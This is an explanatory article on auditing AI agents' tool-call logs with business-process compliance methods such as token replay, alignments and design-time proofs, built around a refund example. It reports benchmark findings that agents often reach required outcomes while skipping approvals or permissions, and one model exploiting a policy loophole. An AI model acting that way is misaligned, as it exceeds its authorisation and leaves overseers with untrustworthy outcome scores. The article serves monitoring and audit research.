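# Auditing AI agents with the compliance-checking methods of business process management

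## Process compliance checking and the records that AI agents leave

Business process management (BPM) deals with how organisations design, run and improve recurring work, such as approving loans, admitting patients or refunding customers. Much of this work is subject to rules. For example, a hospital must inform a patient about the risks of an operation before performing it, and an auditor may later ask the hospital to show that it did. BPM researchers have developed methods for checking whether such rules were followed, using the records that information systems keep.

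AI agents now leave similar records. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task, and the software around the model usually logs each action. The operator's policy states what the agent may, must or must not do, and laws also apply. Checking the log against these rules resembles a familiar BPM problem, except that BPM methods were developed for work whose steps were laid down in advance, while an agent decides on its steps as it goes.

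### Events, cases, traces and process models

*Reviewing Uses of Regulatory Compliance Monitoring* (Klessascheck and Pufahl, 2025) defines a business process as a structured and repeatable set of activities that serves a specific business objective. Handling refunds in a shop is an example, because the same activities recur even though the requests differ.

*Compliance Monitoring in Business Processes* (Ly, Maggi and colleagues, 2015) sets out the fairly settled vocabulary for recorded work. An event is one recorded action. It refers to an activity, such as "approve refund", and belongs to a case, which is a unit of work, such as one customer's refund request. The events of a case, in order, form a trace, and a collection of traces is an event log. An event can also include a time, the person or device that performed the action, and further data such as an amount. Many rules depend on these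 details. One of the paper's sample rules allows only a senior manager to approve orders of more than 1,000 euros. A log that contained only activity names would show that somebody approved the order, but not whether that person had the authority.

Event logs are seldom ready to use, because information systems store tables and messages that somebody has to turn into events and cases. Fahland (2022), in *Extracting and Pre-Processing Event Logs*, calls this extraction modelling, because the analyst chooses whose behaviour to describe and which features of the raw data describe it. If a customer returns two items from one order, the analyst can treat the order as the case or each refund as a separate case. A rule requiring one approval per case would then require one approval under the first choice and two under the second.

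A process model describes every order in which the activities of a process may occur. On a strict reading, anything the model does not show is not allowed. The model is usually a diagram, drawn in a flowchart notation such as BPMN or in the more mathematical notation of Petri nets. Van der Aalst's survey *Business Process Management* treats the process model as the field's fundamental concept, noting that organisations use models to configure the software that supports a process and to understand and improve the process itself.

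### Conformance, compliance and the time of the check

Conformance checking compares a trace with a process model and locates the differences. Compliance checking decides whether a process or a trace satisfies rules that come from policies, contracts or laws. Groefsema, van Beest and Governatori (2022), in *On the Use of the Conformance and Compliance Keywords*, criticize the literature for often using the two words as synonyms although the goals differ. The results can differ too. For example, a clerk who looks up the same order twice may depart from the model without breaking any rule, while a clerk who conforms perfectly to a badly designed model may break the law every time. Klessascheck and Pufahl therefore relay the warning that somebody must prove that the model itself complies before conformance checking is used for regulatory purposes.

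*Can conformance checking monitor process compliance?* (Grohs, Klessascheck and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which even a compliant process model can fit the regulations badly. First, regulations rarely prescribe every aspect of a process, so a full model rules out things that no regulation forbids. Second, regulations cover matters that a diagram of activities cannot express. For example, a company can violate the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, without violating it in any single case, because it handles and stores personal data across many cases and several processes. Grohs and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may be one reason why organisations have not widely adopted conformance checking and often still check compliance by hand.

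A check can take place at design time, at run time or after the fact. The hospital's rule about informing patients shows the difference:

- At design time, an analyst examines the process model and asks whether any path through it reaches the operation without passing the conversation about risks.
- At run time, a monitor (a program that checks events against rules while the work is still going on) can raise an alarm when the operation is about to start and no such conversation is on record.
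- Afterwards, an auditor goes through the completed traces and counts the patients whom nobody informed.

The design-time check covers all future cases at once, but it holds only as long as people follow the design. They often do not, so Klessascheck and Pufahl see a need to monitor the execution as well. The design-time check is even harder to apply to an AI agent, because the agent's instructions and list of tools do not specify the orders in which it may act. Companies have a milder form of the same problem. Ly and colleagues point out that many processes run implicitly across several information systems, so a checker cannot count on having a complete model.

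### Where the methods came from

The idea of a process model that software can act on owes much to the workflow systems of the 1990s, which passed work from one person or program to the next along a prescribed path and recorded what happened. Around 1999, researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology began to use such records as evidence about processes, and this field became known as process mining. Its early work concentrated on discovering a model from the log. Conformance checking followed, first with methods that replay a trace on a model (2004) and later with alignments (about 2010), which find the closest step-by-step match between a trace and a path that the model allows.

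Auditors were among the intended users of conformance checking early on. Van der Aalst and van Hee, with Verdonk of the accounting firm Deloitte, sketched an online auditing tool built around a conformance checker. They argued that information systems had become too complex, and violations of business rules too risky, for auditors to work without such a tool.

Research on legal compliance began separately and earlier. López and Hildebrandt (2024), in *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance*, trace it to 1986, when Sergot and colleagues encoded parts of the British Nationality Act as rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. Their other landmark is 25 May 2018, when the GDPR took effect and made violations more expensive. Between these dates, little of the research was put into practice. They selected 46 studies for close analysis from the 5,018 results of a search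 that ended in 2017. Most of the studies dealt with process design, and few with running or completed cases. Most also offered prototypes without considering the legal specialists who would have to use them. Hashmi, Governatori and colleagues, in *Are We Done with Business Process Compliance*, likewise found that the literature had concentrated on the design, verification and validation of processes.

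The balance has since shifted. Grohs and colleagues drew on 73 studies, up to October 2025, that checked regulatory compliance with data from actual executions. Auditing an agent from its log belongs to this newer branch, so the research that matters most for agents has a shorter history.

BPM researchers have experimented with software agents since the early 1990s. For *Agentic Business Process Management*, Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners about current AI agents. The interviewees named audit logs among their requirements, but none had yet worked with such an agent, so their answers are expectations.

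### What an agent's log contains

A run is one execution of a task by an agent, from the request to the end. Its log typically holds the user's messages, the agent's replies and the tool calls. A tool call is one recorded request by the agent to a program or service, with its arguments and result. For example, a call to a payment service might have the customer's account and the amount as arguments and a confirmation number as the result.

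Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, a system for checking agents against procedural rules, reduce such a log to a bare minimum. Each step is a tuple

c_i = (n_i, a_i, r_i, i),

where n_i is the name of the tool, a_i the arguments, r_i the result and i the position in the run. The trace is the sequence of these tuples. The resemblance to a BPM event is close, since the tool's name plays the part of the activity, the position gives the order, and the arguments and result are the data. The tuple does not say which case the step belongs to. It also leaves out anything that the agent merely writes to the customer, unless the agent sends its messages through a tool.

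That second gap matters because some rules are about what the agent tells people. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (*Beyond Task Completion*, 2026) sort an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating. Looking up an order is reading, paying a refund is writing because it changes the state of the world, and telling the customer about the refund is communicating. A log of only database changes would miss the reading and the communicating.

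Agent logs are also uneven in what they record. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools commonly keep inputs, outputs and run-time data such as durations. They keep the agent's reasoning, and the permissions under which it acted, much less consistently. This is because logging tools can observe a tool call directly, but somebody has to deliberately attach a permission to an action. A log can therefore document an 800 euro payment in full detail without recording who allowed it.

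### Why the outcome is not enough

Benchmarks for AI agents have mostly graded the end state of a run, checking whether the database is in the right state or the answer is correct. Such a grade cannot detect that an agent broke a rule about the order of its steps. Elkoussy and Perez illustrate this with two runs of an agent that answers questions about program code. In one, the agent searches the files, reads them and answers. In the other, it gives the same answer from memory, without opening a file.

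In practice, agents often break procedural rules while reaching the required outcomes. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) turned 47 real cases of patient advocacy (helping patients to obtain care from insurers, clinics and suppliers) into simulations and ran 14 models through each one three times. A program, rather than a language model judge, checked every operation for permission and evidence when the agent attempted it. Of 1,974 runs, 921 reached all the required outcomes, but 254 of those (28%) broke at least one procedural rule. The most common fault was a missing permission, in 164 runs. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, but did so without a violation in only 52.5%. These figures exclude another 134 rules of conduct in the simulations, which a program can't check because they require judgement about the transcript.

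Cao and colleagues report higher numbers, which call for more caution. They re-examined runs on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. Across three models, between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained a violation. But the criteria covered unanswered questions and disregarded customer preferences as well as policy breaches, so the upper figure is not a rate of broken rules. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three models tested. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports the same pattern on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, where 48 of the 58 perfectly scored runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, contained a procedural violation. The rates vary with the rules and the method of judging, but all of these studies find that grading the outcome makes the agent look better than it is.

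### A refund as the worked example

A small example makes it possible to compare the methods on equal terms. A retailer has an AI agent that handles refunds, and a customer asks for 800 euros back. Seven actions can appear in the log:

| Letter | Action |
|---|---|
| I | verify the customer's identity |
| L | look up the order |
| A | a manager approves the refund |
| P | pay the refund |
| N | notify the customer |
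| S | search the returns policy |
| V | reverse the payment |

Each letter stands for an action that succeeded. The letter I means that the customer passed the identity check, and A means that the manager approved, not just that the agent asked.

The retailer's policy has five rules:

- **R1:** No payment before I.
- **R2:** Above 500 euros, no payment before A.
- **R3:** N follows every payment, at once or at some later point.
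- **R4:** If the agent pays without the approval that R2 requires, it must reverse the payment.
- **R5:** Refunds must be reasonable in the circumstances.

Four runs of the agent, each handling one such request, leave these traces:

| Trace | Events | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | I L A P N | The agent obtained approval, paid and notified the customer. |
| T2 | I L P N | The agent paid without approval. |
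| T3 | I L L S A P N | The agent looked up the order twice and searched the returns policy, then obtained approval and paid. |
| T4 | I L P V N | The agent paid without approval, reversed the payment and notified the customer. |

In T1, T2 and T3, the customer ends up with 800 euros and a message. A grader who looked only at this outcome would pass all three, although in T2 the agent broke R2 and then broke R4 by leaving the payment in place. T4 poses a different problem for such a grader, because the account balances look as if no payment was ever made.

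The traces also show the difference between conformance and compliance. Suppose the retailer's process model allows exactly one path for refunds of this size: I, L, A, P, N. T1 conforms to this model. T3 does not, but it satisfies R1 to R4, and searching the returns policy before paying out 800 euros seems, if anything, commendable. In T4 the agent broke R2 and then did what R4 requires, and it is not obvious whether an auditor should record that run as a violation, as compliant, or as something in between. R5 is even harder to check because the letters don't show whether the refund was reasonable, which depends on the goods, the customer's reasons and perhaps the wording of the conversation.

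A retailer could try to avoid these difficulties by prescribing the agent's path. Some evidence suggests this would help. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that reached the outcomes without a violation rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. But someone has to work out a case before they can prescribe a route through it, and much of an agent's appeal is that it can handle requests nobody has worked out in advance. Without a prescribed route, the agent may look up the order once or twice, consult the policy or skip it, and do something different on the next request. Which BPM methods still work when a language model chooses the next step?

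## Comparing a trace with a prescribed process model

The retailer's process model for refunds above 500 euros allows only one path: I, L, A, P, N. The obvious way to audit the agent is to compare each trace with this path and measure how far the agent strayed from it. BPM researchers have mostly done this with token replay and alignments, both of which usually start from a Petri net.

### Petri nets and token replay

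A Petri net consists of places (circles), transitions (boxes) and arrows between them. Places hold tokens, which mark how far a case has come. A transition can fire when every place with an arrow to that transition holds a token. Firing removes one token from each of these places and adds one to each place that the transition's outgoing arrows lead to.

The refund model has six places in a row, numbered 0 to 5, with the transitions I, L, A, P and N between them. A case starts with one token in place 0 and ends with one token in place 5. Petri nets can also express parallel work. A transition with two outgoing arrows starts two branches, and a later transition with two incoming arrows can occur only after both are finished.

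Token replay runs a trace through the net. For each event, the program fires the transition of the same name, and if a token is missing, it inserts the token and carries on. Berti and van der Aalst (2020), in *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking*, define four counters:

- p counts the tokens produced, including the one that starts the case.
- c counts the tokens consumed, including the one that ends it.
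- m counts the missing tokens that the program had to insert.
- r counts the tokens that remain in the net afterwards.

The fitness of the trace is then

fitness = ½ (1 − m/c) + ½ (1 − r/p),

which is 1 for a trace that replays without trouble.

In T2 (I L P N), I and L bring the token to place 2, just before the approval (A). The next event, P, needs a token in place 3, which is empty. The program inserts one there, fires P and N, and reaches the end with the old token still in place 2. This gives p = c = 5 and m = r = 1, so the fitness is 0.80. The leftover token lies just before A and the missing one just after it, so the replay also shows where the fault is.

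In T3 (I L L S A P N), the second L needs one inserted token and leaves one behind. The net has no transition for S, so the program can only skip it. With p = c = 7 and m = r = 1, the fitness is 0.86. This compliant run scores slightly higher than the violating one, but for poor reasons. The replay ignored the search, and the fault at the second L counts for less because the trace is longer. By the same arithmetic, an agent that skipped the approval in a procedure of 20 steps would score 0.95.

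Berti and van der Aalst also describe a problem called token flooding. Inserted tokens can enable later transitions that should have been blocked, so further deviations go unnoticed. Suppose the agent repeats every step after the first, producing the trace I L L A A P P N N and paying the customer 1,600 euros. The token inserted for the second order lookup (L) also enables the second approval, payment and notification, so the replay finds only one missing token and the run scores 0.90. Berti and van der Aalst propose ways to recognise such superfluous tokens, but most researchers had by then switched to alignments.

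### Alignments

An alignment matches a trace with a complete path through the model, and an optimal alignment is the cheapest such match. Carmona et al. (2022), in *Conformance Checking*, distinguish three kinds of step:

- In a synchronous move, the trace and the model advance together on the same activity.
- In a log move, only the trace advances, because the agent did something that the model does not allow at that point.
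- In a model move, only the model advances, because the agent left out something that the model requires.

The symbol ≫ marks the side that stands still. T2 needs one model move:

| T2 | I | L | ≫ | P | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | I | L | A | P | N |

T3 needs two log moves:

| T3 | I | L | L | S | A | P | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | I | L | ≫ | ≫ | A | P | N |

A cost function assigns a number to each move. The standard one assigns 0 to a synchronous move and 1 to any other visible move, so T2 has a total cost of 1 and T3 has a total cost of 2. T3 has a second optimal alignment with the same cost, in which the first L is the superfluous one. If the program returned that alignment, it would flag a different event.

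A program can find an optimal alignment by searching for the shortest route on a map. Each point is a pair of positions, one in the trace and one in the model. For T2 there are 5 × 6 = 30 points. A log move goes one step along the trace, a model move goes one step along the model, and a synchronous move takes both steps at once and adds nothing to the route's length. The usual search method, A*, estimates the remaining distance from each point and follows the promising routes first, so it rarely has to visit the whole map.

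Costs grow with the length of the trace, so Carmona et al. divide by the worst case, in which nothing matches and every event and every required activity is a separate move:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the cheapest alignment) / (cost if nothing matches).

T2 has four events and the model has five activities, so its fitness is 1 − 1/(4+5) = 0.89. T3 has seven events, so its fitness is 1 − 2/(7+5) = 0.83. The trace with the doubled refund has four log moves, so its fitness is 0.71, compared with 0.90 under token replay.

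The search can require a great deal of computation for other models. Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete for safe nets, in which no place ever holds more than one token. This remains true even if every case can finish properly. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, for which no known method is fast in every case. The problem is NP-complete for process trees, which are simpler models made of nested blocks, but it is tractable if each activity occurs only once in the tree.

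Most of the difficulty comes from parallel branches. Ten branches of ten steps each can be in about 26 billion combinations of positions, and the search may have to consider many of them. Schwanen and van der Aalst show that the computation time grows only polynomially if the number of tokens has a fixed limit, as in the refund model with its single token. Checking even a very long agent run against a fixed sequence therefore takes little computation. It may take much more if the retailer gives the agent more freedom by letting many activities run in parallel.

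### Fitness and precision

*Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions* by Syring, Tax and van der Aalst (2019) describes fitness, also called recall, as the share of the observed behaviour that the model allows. It describes the counterpart of fitness, precision, as the share of the allowed behaviour that occurred in the log.

A retailer that disliked T3's low score could raise it by making the model more permissive. At the extreme, if the model permitted all seven actions in any order, all four traces would have a fitness of 1, including the two in which the agent paid without approval. A low precision score reveals that a model is too permissive. Carmona et al. calculate precision by counting, before each event, how many activities the model allows next and how many came next in the log after the same beginning. Over the 21 events of the four traces,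 the permissive model allows 147 continuations and the log contains 31, which gives a precision of 0.21. The strict model has a precision of 1 on T1, the only trace that fits it.

But precision describes the model and the log together. The retailer can use it to see that the permissive model is too loose to be informative, though it doesn't identify the runs that broke the policy.

### Why the unapproved payment scores higher

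The table compares the four traces on rules R1 to R4 and on both fitness scores.

| Trace | Rules broken | Fitness by token replay | Alignment cost | Fitness by alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: I L A P N | none | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| T2: I L P N | R2, R4 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.89 |
| T3: I L L S A P N | none | 0.86 | 2 | 0.83 |
| T4: I L P V N | R2 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.80 |

Alignment gives T2, the run with the unapproved payment, a higher score than T3, which broke no rule. An auditor who investigated only runs scoring below 0.85 would question T3 and miss T2. In T4, the agent reversed the unapproved payment, as R4 requires, but the reversal lowered the score from 0.89 to 0.80 because the model has no step for it. Averaging obscures the violations further, since the log as a whole has a seemingly respectable fitness of 0.88 even though the agent made two of the four payments without approval.

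The problem is not specific to these examples, because an alignment with standard costs counts every step that deviates from the model, while the policy restricts only a few steps and their order. If the agent performs each of the five actions exactly once, there are 120 orders. Ten of them satisfy R1 to R4, but the model allows only one of the ten. An agent that looks up the order before verifying the customer's identity (L I A P N) breaks no rule, yet this swap has an alignment cost of 2, twice that of skipping the manager's approval.

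Compliant runs can also be much further from the model. If the agent looks up the order ten more times than necessary, the fitness falls to 0.50. So no fitness threshold can separate compliant runs from violations, because a serious violation can be one step from the model while a harmless run can be any number of steps from it. This holds only if the policy permits many paths that the model doesn't list. If the retailer required exactly these five steps, T3 would be a violation too, and the only question would be which run was worse.

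Developers of AI agents face the same problem, but mostly don't use Petri nets. They often compare an agent's tool calls with a reference run. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating agents, calculates precision, the share of the agent's calls that match the reference, and recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made. This is a different sense of precision from the one above. The F1 score is the usual way to combine the two measures. With the path I L A P N as the reference, T2 has an F1 of 0.89 and T3 has 0.83. These equal the alignment scores, because the two formulas give the same result for a single reference sequence when the matching calls come in the same order. *AuditKIT* states that its scores measure adherence to the reference, not success at the task.

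*DynSTEER* (2026), another method for evaluating agents, criticizes single-path matching for penalizing legitimate alternative routes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise lists brittleness to valid variations as a weakness of code-based checks. In its example, Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task from τ²-bench by finding a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better result. An airline might object to the loophole, but the test could not distinguish an unexpected solution from a mistake.

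The reversal matters more when the score is used for training. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model with a reward that gave one-quarter weight to e^(−d), where d is the distance between the agent's trace and a reference trace. On the refund example, this term would be 0.37 for T2 and 0.14 for T3, so it would favour skipping the approval. Their own tasks had a fixed procedure, which makes using the distance easier to justify, and half of the reward came from a separate score for obeying rules. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) also bases a training reward on alignments, but applies it to the steps of a model's reasoning.

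### Repairing the score

The alignment gives more detail than the score that summarizes it. It shows that T2 lacks an approval and that T3 has an extra lookup and a search, and with only four traces, any competent auditor can tell which of these matters. But Carmona et al. warn that an industrial log can easily produce thousands of deviations, and that ranking them by frequency may not put the important ones first. With an AI agent, the most frequent deviations may well be harmless repetitions.

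The auditor could instead put this knowledge into the cost function, which alignments allow. Schwanen and van der Aalst mention cost functions that treat certain activities as milestones and assign an excessive cost to skipping them. Suppose that a missing approval costs 10, extra lookups and searches cost 0, and every other unmatched move still costs 1. T3 now correctly ranks above T2, because T3 has a cost of 0 and a fitness of 1, while T2 has a cost of 10 and a fitness of 0.41.

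The method also fails when the approval comes too late. In the trace I L P A N, the agent pays first and asks the manager afterwards, which breaks R2. One possible alignment reports a missing approval before the payment, with a penalty of 10, and a superfluous approval after it. Another accepts the approval where it stands, treats the actual payment as superfluous and inserts a new payment after the approval, for a total penalty of 2. The search always picks the alignment with the lowest total penalty, so the penalty of 10 never applies, and the run has a fitness of 0.89.

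The retailer can fix this by giving superfluous payments a high weight as well. It then has to consider the next combination, and it also has to choose a weight for every action the agent might take outside the model. Weights can correct the ranking of known deviations, but the person who sets them must already know the rules and has to express them indirectly, as numbers.

Approval is necessary only above 500 euros, so a model for all refunds would have one path with A and one without it, and a data condition on the amount would decide between them. T2 fits the path without approval perfectly if the program ignores the amount, but it violates the condition because the refund was 800 euros. Similar conditions can test whether the approver had the authority to approve the refund. Data conditions don't resolve the mismatches in T3, whose extra lookup and search remain unmatched whatever the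 amount.

Checking each log separately can miss a violation. Carmona et al. describe a bank manager who opens a neighbour's loan application out of curiosity. The process log contains no event for this, and the data-access log shows only an authorised manager reading an application. The problem appears only when a program checks both logs together and finds that the access belonged to no case. An AI agent with broad reading rights could similarly open customers' orders that are unrelated to any case.

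*Towards Multi-perspective conformance checking with fuzzy sets* (2020) adds graded costs, so that a value halfway between the limit and a clearly unacceptable value has a cost of 0.5 instead of 1. This could help an auditor decide which breaches to examine first. Graded costs would be poorly suited to deciding whether a breach occurred, since R2's limit is exactly 500 euros. They also can't grade a missing approval, because the manager either approved or did not.

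### Relaxing the match

A simpler repair is to ignore extra actions. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents written in Java, has a strict mode, where the tool calls must match the expected sequence exactly, and a relaxed mode, where other calls may come between the expected ones. In the relaxed mode, T1 and T3 pass while T2 and T4 fail, which is correct for R2.

The relaxed mode still makes errors in both directions. It would pass I L P A P N, in which the agent pays without approval, obtains approval and pays again, because the trace contains the expected calls in order. (*AgentTrustCI* has a separate check that can forbid repeating a tool, which would catch this run.) It would also fail L I A P N, the harmless swap. Anthropic's own refund example goes further and lists only the required calls: verify the identity, process a refund of at most 100 dollars, and send a confirmation.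 If this list implies no order, the harmless swap would pass, but so would a trace in which approval came after the payment.

Another option is to list several acceptable routes, which *AuditKIT* supports. The refund example would need ten routes even without repeated actions or searches.

### Where a prescribed model is realistic

Some work does have a fixed procedure, and the objection is much weaker there. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes stages that belong to the process the user delegated from stages the agent uses to organise its own work. A required approval is of the first kind, since even a correct forecast cannot take effect without it. Researching first and adding citations later is of the second kind, and a different arrangement would work equally well if the report were equally well sourced. An auditor therefore has good reason to compare the agent's trace with a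 model of the delegated process, but little reason to do so for stages the agent devised itself.

Regulated customer service is the clearest candidate. *CXBench* (2026) contains 120 tasks from banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In its opening example, two agents file the same dispute about an unauthorised transaction, but only one gives the customer a notice that the case requires. A model move reveals this kind of omission. *Beyond IVR* (2026) represents customer-support procedures as graphs and scores how closely an agent follows the mandated sequence. *SOP-Bench* (2025) includes a content-moderation procedure in which the agent checks for bots, calculates trust and severity scores and reaches a decision from a fixed table. All three use procedures written in advance for kinds of case that recur.

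Many deployments are mixed, and a process model can be too. *Conformance Checking of Mixed-paradigm Process Models* (van Dongen, De Smedt and colleagues, 2020) combines a Petri net with declarative constraints, which forbid or require certain patterns and leave everything else open. In its example, an order normally goes from receipt through invoice and shipment to completion, but the customer can cancel it at any time. Drawing every possible cancellation into the net would clutter it, so constraints handle cancellations instead, for example by forbidding an invoice after a cancellation. The paper's program aligns the trace with the net and, at each step, blocks activities that would violate a constraint.

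The retailer could similarly prescribe only the part of the run around the payment. It would keep only events I, A, P and N from the trace and compare them with a small net in which I and A run in parallel, P follows both, and N comes last. T1 and T3 then fit, T2 and T4 lack an approval, the late approval fails, and all ten harmless orders pass. Carmona et al. report that Ramezani and colleagues translated typical accounting rules into small Petri nets of this kind. The net is still too strict in places, since a refund in two instalments would raise a false alarm, but it is far closer to the policy than the full sequence.

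Filtering works only if the retailer knows which actions to keep. If the agent can also issue store credit and nobody has classified that as a payment, the filter removes the event and the trace shows no violation. Classifying actions is manageable for a customer-service agent with seven well-defined tools, but not for a coding agent with access to a command line, because the same tool can list a directory or delete a database, and the agent's next task may need steps that no earlier task needed.

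Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, reserves strict assertions for simple tasks with one optimal solution. For more complex tasks, it recommends looser checks based on the outcome rather than a rigid tool sequence. That is sensible for testing whether an agent is competent, but an outcome check would also have passed T2.

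## Agents without a complete process model

The retailer could write a process model for refunds because it knew how a refund should go. Nobody can do this for an agent that receives a new kind of task every day. This is the main objection to auditing agents with BPM methods:

1. Conformance checking needs a model of all allowed behaviour.
2. Nobody can list everything an agent might do.
3. Therefore, conformance checking does not apply to agents.

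Both premises are partly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because one premise is about allowed behaviour and the other is about possible behaviour.

### Possible behaviour and allowed behaviour

For the most part, nobody can list everything an agent might do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes agents that choose tools while running, from registries that the provider did not know about when it assessed the system under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, but no such agreement can exist for a tool the agent has only just found. Even a fixed set of tools allows too many combinations to list. The seven actions in the refund example can form about 330 million different traces of up to ten events.

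But a process model can describe traces without listing them. *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020) points out that a model with a loop describes infinitely many executions. The permissive refund model, in which any action can follow any other, covers all 330 million traces and every longer one.

Agents are also more regular than the objection suggests, at least in the names of their actions. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public datasets of agent runs, including coding, web browsing and customer service. It reduced each message or tool call to a label, which left between 6 and 42 different labels per dataset. Knowing the previous label removed 51–68% of the uncertainty about the next one. However, the labels leave out the arguments, so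 a refund of 8 euros and one of 8,000 euros get the same label.

Human work has never been fully specified either, and BPM methods have had to cope with that. BPM researchers use the term case management for work such as social care, where staff decide on the next step as the case develops. Ordinary processes also have exceptions, such as a customer who dies before the refund arrives, and workarounds. A nurse may record a dose on paper during a computer failure and enter it hours later, so that the log shows the events in the wrong order.

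*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional BPM governance relied on bounded workflows in which deviations were manageable exceptions. Somebody can look into a deviation if it occurs in 1 case in 100, but if every run takes a somewhat different route, there is no normal case to deviate from. Agents are therefore more like case workers than clerks with a fixed procedure, and prescribed models never suited case work well.

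The stronger reply, to the first premise, is that an auditor can decide whether a given trace is allowed without knowing which traces are possible. R2 forbids paying more than 500 euros before a manager approves. Because the rule refers only to the payment, the amount and the approval, it classifies every trace as allowed or forbidden, including traces with actions that nobody anticipated. An unlisted action causes trouble only if it is a payment under another name, which is a problem of labelling the events.

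So the objection holds against models that prescribe a full path, but not against checking in general. There is still a real loss in the checks made before the agent runs.

### Proving that every path complies

Design-time checking can prove that no path through a process breaks a rule. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest, 2021) calls a process fully compliant if all of its traces satisfy the rules, partially compliant if at least one does, and non-compliant if none does.

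The process models studied have no loops and are made of nested sequences, choices and parallel branches. Each task is annotated with the facts that hold after it. For example, the task "a manager approves" makes the fact "approved" true. A rule requires something to hold either at some point during an interval or throughout it. The interval can be the whole trace or run from a trigger to a deadline.

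The difficulty depends on how many rules there are, whether they have triggers, and above all whether their conditions are single facts or logical formulas:

| Question about the model | Conditions are single facts | Conditions can be formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Does every path comply? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Does at least one path comply? | polynomial time for one rule without a trigger; open in 2021 for one rule with a trigger; NP-complete for several rules | NP-complete |

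"Polynomial time" means the running time grows manageably with the size of the model and the rules. When checking compliance is coNP-complete, a single bad path refutes compliance, but no known method quickly rules out bad paths in every case.

To prove the hard case, we can turn any logical formula into a process with one choice for each variable, where one branch makes the variable true and the other makes it false. The only rule is that the formula must hold throughout. The process is fully compliant exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables, and checking this is known to be coNP-complete. With 30 choices, the process has more than a billion paths.

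When rules refer only to single facts, a program can check them without going through the paths. The method in the 2020 paper by Colombo Tosatto and colleagues searches for one violation, such as a trigger followed by a deadline with the required fact missing in between. It treats the process as a tree of nested blocks, works out what each block could contribute to a violation, and combines the results from the leaves up to the root. The table shows that proving that all paths comply can be easier than finding one that does. This is because the program can check each rule separately for a violation, whereas a compliant path has to satisfy all the rules together.

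R2 belongs to the easy class if the retailer's model has a separate task for payments above 500 euros, because a single fact, "large refund paid", can then act as the trigger. If the rule instead combines "refund paid" with "amount above 500 euros", its trigger is a formula and the general problem is hard.

All these results assume a process model that generates the paths. A language model generates an agent's paths, and nobody has a usable description of the sequences it can produce. The retailer could use the permissive model instead, since it includes everything the agent can do with the seven actions. But then the proof fails, because the permissive model allows a trace that contains only a payment. The same happens with any rule that the available actions can break, so the check is easy to compute but always shows that the agent could misbehave.

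Compliance can again be proved in advance if ordinary software restricts the agent. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) describes a language for defining how people and agents share software development. Its protocol prevents work from being dispatched until a validation step has taken place. This guarantees that the step occurs, although the validating agent may still judge badly. Similarly, the retailer's payment service could reject any refund above 500 euros that lacks a recorded approval. If the agent has no other way to pay, the retailer can prove that all future runs will comply with R2 by examining the payment service alone.

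Some rules are harder to enforce with a gate. A gate can block a payment, but it can't make the agent notify the customer afterwards, as R3 requires. To guarantee that notification, the payment service would have to send the message itself. R5 requires refunds to be reasonable, which isn't a condition a gate can test.

*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) takes a more general approach. It starts with a set of allowed strategies for each agent, where a strategy determines what the agent does in each situation. A program can then verify that every trace satisfies a further requirement, however the agents choose among their strategies. The paper also defines guardrailing, which detects when no allowed strategy can explain what an agent has done so far. The verification does not cover an agent that leaves its allowed strategies, which a language model can do unless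 something stops it.

Checking a recorded trace needs none of this. The trace is finite and its events have already happened, so the checker does not have to consider what else the agent could have done. Elkoussy and Perez rely on this when they adapt conformance checking to agents, treating each tool call as a typed event tied to particular entities. The retailer can establish that T2 broke R2 without knowing anything about the language model behind the agent. However, this result covers only T2, whereas a proof would also have covered next week's refunds.

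### Discovering a model from the log

If nobody can write a model of the agent's behaviour, perhaps a program can derive one from the log. This is called process discovery. The simplest version counts how often one action comes directly after another and draws an arrow for each pair. The four refund traces contain 17 such steps:

| Step | Count |
|---|---|
| I → L | 4 |
| P → N | 3 |
| L → P | 2 |
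| A → P | 2 |
| L → A, L → L, L → S, S → A, P → V, V → N | 1 each |

The result is a directly-follows graph. More elaborate methods also look for choices, loops and parallel branches. Standard discovery methods do not work very well on agent logs. Cho and colleagues found that these methods tend to produce "flower models", like the permissive refund model, in which almost any step can follow any other.

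Their own method produces a directly-follows graph in the form of an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. The program first arranges the traces in a tree, so that traces with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges all points that the agent reached by the same action and drops most transitions that occurred only once. The automata had only 7 to 43 states but could replay at least 99.7% of the steps in runs that were not used to build them. On τ²-bench, one automaton built from the traces of four language models replayed the runs of each model perfectly. This suggests that, at least on that benchmark, the order of actions depends more on the tools and tasks than on the choice of language model.

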